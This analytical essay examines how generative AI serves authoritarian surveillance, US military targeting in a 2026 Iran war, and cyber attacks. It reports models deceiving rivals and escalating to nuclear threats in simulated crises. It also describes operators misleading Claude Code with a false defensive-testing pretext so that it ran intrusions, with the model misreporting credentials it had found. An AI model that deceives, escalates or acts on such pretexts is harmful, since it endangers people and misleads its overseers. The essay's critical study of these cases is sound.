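Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, make a different objection. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for calling someone risky. If the threshold is low, the police harass many harmless people and provoke a backlash, but if it's high, they miss real opponents. Because real opponents are rare, even an accurate system makes many mistakes. In a city of 10 million people with 1,000 protest organisers, a system that catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 101,000 people, of whom 900 are organisers.

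Anastasopoulos and Lian think better engineering can't remove this dilemma. Strictly speaking they're right, but engineering can shrink it by reducing both kinds of error. Language models might help a lot, because a program that can read people's messages could check those 101,000 names again at little cost. Some rulers also accept a huge number of false alarms. In Xinjiang, surveillance works as the authorities intended, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*.

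The dilemma is harder to escape when people adapt. Chinese citizens wear masks, use coded language and move from public posts to private chats. During the protests of November 2022, they held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for censors to find. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Governments Use Tech to Erode Democracy* (2026) summarises an argument by Nathan Law, a former Hong Kong legislator, that the more tightly a state represses speech, the less useful data it has for training its censorship systems. Local officials make the data worse because Beijing judges them on stability, which gives them an incentive to manipulate the figures.

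### Feldstein's view in 2026

In their September 2026 introduction to ten essays on technology and politics, Feldstein and Joshi argue that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency. Security forces can search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage together, much faster than people could. The falling cost of running advanced models makes this affordable for poorer states, a result Feldstein and Joshi describe as the "democratization" of repression.

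There is fairly good evidence that AI increases scale and speed, since Chinese censorship and Russian call transcription both involve more material than officials could read. The evidence that it improves efficiency is weaker. Models have become cheaper to run, but the clearest recent evidence from inside a Chinese operation showed that it had hundreds of employees, and Russia spent money on Spider and got nothing usable.

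Feldstein and Joshi also cite a rise in the average score for digital repression from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and in the number of countries above the average from 86 to 91. They say that AI is "undoubtedly" a big factor. The scores can't show that by themselves, because they also cover internet shutdowns and other measures that don't need AI. The count of countries is also a poor guide because the average itself changed. If every country had become more repressive by the same amount, the count would have stayed the same.

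Feldstein also makes the more hopeful claim that the same technologies help people hold governments to account. In Hungary, exposure of corruption and new channels outside state-controlled media helped to unseat a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones and social media forced leaders from office. These examples are evidence about the effects of phones and social media, but they provide little evidence about AI.

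There are better examples, though on a smaller scale. After Venezuela's stolen election in July 2024, a group of Latin American media organisations used two AI-generated newscasters to present the news so that the government couldn't retaliate against real ones. Belarusian activists created an AI candidate for the February 2024 parliamentary election to draw attention to the risks that opponents of the government faced. *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (Cevallos, 2025) describes both, along with groups that use AI to organise evidence of human-rights abuses. These uses protect people and save time, but nobody has shown that they changed a government's behaviour.

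Activists also tend to get new tools late. Cevallos estimates that they often wait a year or more for the resources to respond to a new technology, and the Ash Center's *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025) warns that slow adoption may be widening the gap with autocrats. CANVAS, which trains nonviolent movements, surveyed its own partners and found that 97.1% of respondents wanted to learn more about using AI in their work, though many presumably weren't using it much yet. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that activists depend on models they can run themselves. A model on a private computer doesn't send a dissident's questions to a company, and a government can't cut off access by giving a company an order.

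Feldstein's position has shifted slightly since 2023. In the 2023 interview, he treated the hopes of the early 2010s, when social media seemed to favour protesters, as largely disappointed. He gives protesters more credit in the 2026 essay. He also describes AI repression there as newly widespread, used in 2021 mainly by "a small number of repressive states". That fits badly with his own *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), which found at least 75 of 176 countries using AI for surveillance. The two accounts are compatible if the later one covers only the use of AI against political opponents, but then the 2019 figure can't be used as a baseline for how fast repression has spread.

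### The same tools in democracies

Democracies were early buyers of AI surveillance. In the 2019 survey, 51% of advanced democracies used it, compared with 37% of closed autocracies, although the survey counted ordinary policing as well as abuse. In 2023 Feldstein told Gould that democracies could not credibly set norms for others until they controlled their own practices. He cited an American company that had sold police forces access to billions of images taken from the internet, and the use of Israeli spyware in Mexico.

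Feldstein and Joshi report that digital repression has since risen in the United States, Argentina and Italy, all from low levels. In 2024 Argentina's security ministry set up a unit to predict crimes with machine learning and to patrol social media. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. The planned review is close to flagging dissent by its meaning, and a student could lose the right to stay in the country because of a mistake.

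People targeted in a democracy have more ways to fight back. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the US government's policy of arresting and deporting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. But by then the government had detained several students, and others had probably decided to keep quiet.

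## Military, intelligence and cyber uses

Armed forces, like the police in an authoritarian state, collect far more intercepts, images and reports than their staff can read, which makes language models useful to both. In a war, though, a mistake in a summary can lead to a missile strike. Neither of the short public descriptions of Feldstein's 2023 article names a particular military use, so only his general claim of an enormous potential impact can be tested. The best test so far is the US and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The American military used targeting software that included a language model in that war.

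Generative AI can easily get credit or blame for what older software does. The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system contains traditional AI, as the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a panel discussion held about three months into the war. Israel's Lavender, which flagged Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, classifies people and doesn't generate text. Autonomous weapons are a separate problem, because a language model in a headquarters is used several steps before a strike and a person still gives the order.

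### How a language model enters targeting

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how the American military plans strikes, drawing on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff use satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, from which operations staff write orders for the units.

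The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, speeds up several of these steps. It began in the 2010s as Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone video. Shanahan, who directed that project, told the panel that the system now draws on about 170 sources of information. Feldstein says Claude was added in 2023, which is probably too early, since Palantir and Anthropic announced their defence partnership in November 2024. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scans and summarises relevant documents for the system. Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps the other parts work together and doesn't itself recommend targets. Maven can suggest and rank targets, and an officer then approves or rejects each one.

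Suppose an officer asks about a walled compound and the model condenses 20 reports into two sentences that call it an active headquarters. The newest report might be ten years old, and the summary might leave out the date. Five of the reports might repeat a single source but look like independent confirmation. The model might also invent a detail. The officer could catch these problems by reading all 20 reports, but would then lose the time the summary saved. If the last hundred summaries were accurate, the officer would have even less reason to check. Shanahan worries about this sort of "cognitive surrender". He says the Pentagon should have tested these models in isolation before using them in combat, and he isn't convinced that it did.

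The danger also depends on the type of target. Staff choose and vet a "deliberate" target in advance, sometimes years before a war. A "dynamic" target, such as a commander leaving a bunker, appears during the fighting, and Shanahan said that nominating and approving it can take less than ten minutes. He also said that in every American war, commanders work through the prepared list for about two weeks and then start asking for more targets. A system that can always find more makes it tempting to approve them without much thought.

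Language models can also help plan more than single strikes. MP-IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* describes Hermes, an experimental model that a team from Scale AI built for a US Marine Corps school. The school used it in an exercise on deterring an adversary without going to war. Errors in this kind of planning are harder to spot because planners can't check a strategy against a satellite photograph.

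### The Iran war

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran and over 13,000 in about 38 days. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said they relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that his command used AI and said people made the final decisions.

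Claude's role is disputed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that the military was using Claude extensively but that Claude did not draw up target lists. The source has an obvious interest in saying so, although Defense One's account matches. The two versions may be closer than they sound, because a model that summarises the evidence on a thousand sites can influence which ones an officer picks without proposing any.

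It is also unclear how much speed the language model added. Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War*, quotes a book on Project Maven which puts American capacity at under 100 targets a day before the system, 1,000 with it and 5,000 once it included language models. But the actual average in Iran was about 340 a day, well below the book's figure for Maven without language models. Feldstein also notes that by 2020, before ChatGPT existed, twenty soldiers using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

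On the first day a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Many people immediately suspected AI. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military investigation found that officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once been part of the Iranian base next door, and Iran had fenced it off sometime between 2013 and 2016. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the human analysts who compiled the target list over many years.

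Later reports made the failure look less like a simple oversight. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, says an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the military's systems didn't share the note. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were in the targeting software. All these accounts rely on unnamed officials. In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had still not released its findings.

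So Claude probably didn't choose the school. Defense One still blames Maven's speed for letting staff produce targets faster than they could validate them. The old error was in the database regardless of Maven's speed, but the CNN report suggests that haste stopped people from correcting it.

### What Feldstein concluded about civilian harm

Feldstein argues that a faster targeting process removes sign-offs that looked inefficient but worked as checks. He says officers with about 70 seconds to decide will tend to approve, which leads to more errors and more civilian deaths. He cites *New York Times* reporting that verified damage to at least 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities in Iran, while the Iranian Red Crescent counted 763 schools and 316 healthcare facilities. He concludes that human oversight is largely symbolic when the process is this compressed, and that the military should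 slow down in such cases.

In 2024 the Pentagon set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which Feldstein equates with one every 72 seconds. A thousand an hour is one every 3.6 seconds, and the 72-second figure is correct only if 20 people share the task. It is therefore a goal for each member of a team. Nobody has published how long reviewers in the Iran war spent on each decision. Many people work at once, and staff had vetted many of the targets for the war's first day long before.

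His other evidence comes from Gaza, where Israeli officers reportedly approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, with errors in about 10% of cases. This is a serious warning about rushed approval, but Lavender isn't a language model, and identifying a person as a militant is a different task from identifying a building. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Feldstein said he didn't know the error rate in Iran, and that the figure was either classified or nobody had worked it out. It can't be calculated from the counts of damaged schools, because they don't show which targets AI had helped to find, and Admiral Cooper had implied to the Senate that Israeli munitions caused some of the incidents.

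Feldstein is right that nothing in the war supports the claim that language models make targeting more precise. We don't know whether they make it less precise, but his worry about scale doesn't depend on that. If 2% of strikes hit the wrong place, 100 strikes produce two errors and 1,000 produce 20. An army that becomes somewhat more accurate could still kill many more civilians if it attacks much more often.

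### Could better information spare civilians?

Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks generative AI has no place in targeting, whether in decision support or autonomous weapons. She says the models fabricate outputs, are often only about 50% accurate, and are unlikely to solve tasks outside their training data. In her view, arguments about human oversight distract from these problems. The 50% figure can't apply to every task, since summarising a report is easier than judging whether a man is a fighter. Models have also improved quickly. But war produces situations with few precedents, against an enemy who is trying to mislead, and human approval doesn't correct a false summary.

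The Minab strike is also the best example of how AI could help prevent targeting errors. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Shanahan would like AI to flag conflicts between sources, such as a public map that shows a school where the target database shows a barracks. Language models are fairly good at this, and a false alarm would waste only some time. Shanahan also thinks that people hold machines to a higher standard than human analysts, who have plenty of biases. He and Feldstein want the Pentagon to measure how well these systems performed in the war, and Shanahan wants it to compare people, machines and the two together. No such comparison has been published.

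The effect on civilians depends on how commanders use the time AI saves. Shanahan used to say that AI would give analysts more time to review each target, but he told the panel he was no longer sure, because the pressure to do more had become so intense.

Critics also fear that this way of working dehumanises war by turning people into entries on a screen. Feldstein reports that officers could complete a targeting package in "four clicks". Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, told the panel that waging war remotely makes it easier to ignore the moral consequences. This was already true of bombers and drones, and frightened soldiers have also committed many atrocities at close range. But software also removes much of the tedious work that used to limit how many people an army could decide to kill in a day. Feldstein cites the Israeli legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, who argues that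 the pace and scale of AI-enabled targeting could erode the principle of restraint behind the laws of war.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If commanders ask models for strategic advice, it matters whether the models lean towards escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The crises included disputes over territory and scarce resources. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, sent a public signal, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

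The models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). They rarely launched full strategic attacks. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. The models also tried to deceive each other.

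This kind of game differs greatly from the work of a military staff. The models had no colleagues to argue with and no real population to lose, and they may have treated the crisis as a contest to win. The sample is small, and newer models could behave differently. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's, told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that the main effect is how machines change people's thinking about escalation and risk. Measuring that effect would require human officers in the experiment. The results are still a good reason to test a model's advice for a bias towards escalation before relying on it.

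### What slows military adoption

The Pentagon regards the Iran war as proof that AI-enabled warfare works. Stanley (2026), its chief AI official, told Congress in May that the question now was how to extend it to over three million users. Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, is much less impressed in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in August. He interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, industry and universities, and found that the US military mostly uses AI for narrow tasks, such as processing data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. AI made the air strikes on Iran faster and more numerous, but it did not bring strategic success or change how America fights.

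Steckler uses autonomous drones as a case study to identify eight bottlenecks. Decades of military dominance have left the armed forces with entrenched habits, slow procurement and a weakened industrial base. A war with a power like China would remove most of the political obstacles, but perhaps too late, because factories can't quickly replace Chinese drone parts and an army would still have to rewrite its doctrine and retrain its people.

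Steckler accepts that software is easier to build and spread than drones, so his findings probably overstate the delay for language models. Adding Claude to Maven, for example, did not require a new factory. He would also keep some of the delays, and wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight instead of cutting them, partly because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust.

### Who sets the limits

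Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him to accept "all lawful use" or face designation as a supply chain risk. That sanction is normally for foreign adversaries, according to *Pentagon-Anthropic Clash Reaches Inflection Point* (2026). Three days later, on the eve of the war, Hegseth ordered the designation and quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted the government's terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

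A Pentagon official called it undemocratic for a company to restrict the military in this way. The objection has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management. But a supplier that thinks its product isn't reliable enough for a task has good reason to refuse, and the government can buy elsewhere. OpenAI's deal also shows that one company's refusal can achieve little when a competitor is willing. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons didn't cover decision support, so the military could use Claude in Iran without breaching it.

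American policy doesn't forbid autonomous weapons. Shanahan explained that the governing directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and two senior reviews. Human Rights Watch says that a January 2026 memo apparently dropped the human-judgment requirement, yet Shanahan described the requirement as policy months later. In July three members of the House introduced a bill that would require human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use of AI-enabled weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. That check is sensible, but it might not have saved the school in Minab, where the faulty source was a database that people had compiled.

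Feldstein testified at a congressional human rights hearing in September, where witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

International support for declarations on military AI has fallen. Around 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed one in Seoul in 2024. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a similar declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The non-binding text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for testing, training and clear chains of command. Governments fear that limits would bind them and not their rivals. The Belfer Center notes that general-purpose models have made military AI easier for states with smaller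 economies to adopt, so the number of governments that would have to agree is growing.

### *Bytes and Bullets*

Feldstein's book on technology and war came out in July 2026. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Steve Feldstein on Bytes, Bullets, Blood and Borders*, that Ukraine's resistance in 2022 pushed him to develop the book's argument. He had expected the country to hold out for two or three weeks, but it used drones to hold the line. He attributes this partly to "open innovation". During the Cold War, the US government funded most research and kept the results to itself, but much of the technology later became available to anyone who could pay for it.

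The book treats the outcome of technological competition as open. According to New Books Network's *Steve Feldstein, "Bytes and Bullets"*, he argues that small states, armed groups and private companies with the right engineers can now challenge much stronger opponents. This extends his 2023 claim about generative AI to technology in general and places more emphasis on who has access to it. It also makes generative AI look less central, because Ukraine and Iran did most of their damage with cheap drones, and Feldstein told the Council on Foreign Relations that until recently very few drones contained any AI. Language models have so far been most useful to the side that already had satellites, analysts and missiles. His 2023 worry about missing facts reappears in the book as an open question about who, if anyone, will limit the decisions that machines take over from people.

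### Cyber attacks

Small groups have a better chance of benefiting from generative AI in cyber attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made a handful of decisions in each attack. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the model sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

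Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. On this evidence, states run the more ambitious campaigns, but criminals have probably gained more relative to what they could do before. Governments already employ skilled hackers, and AI lets them attack more targets at once, whereas a single criminal can now do the work of a team. There is much less public evidence that terrorists have benefited. They may lack interest more than ability, since stolen data is more useful to a spy or an extortionist than to someone who wants to frighten the public.
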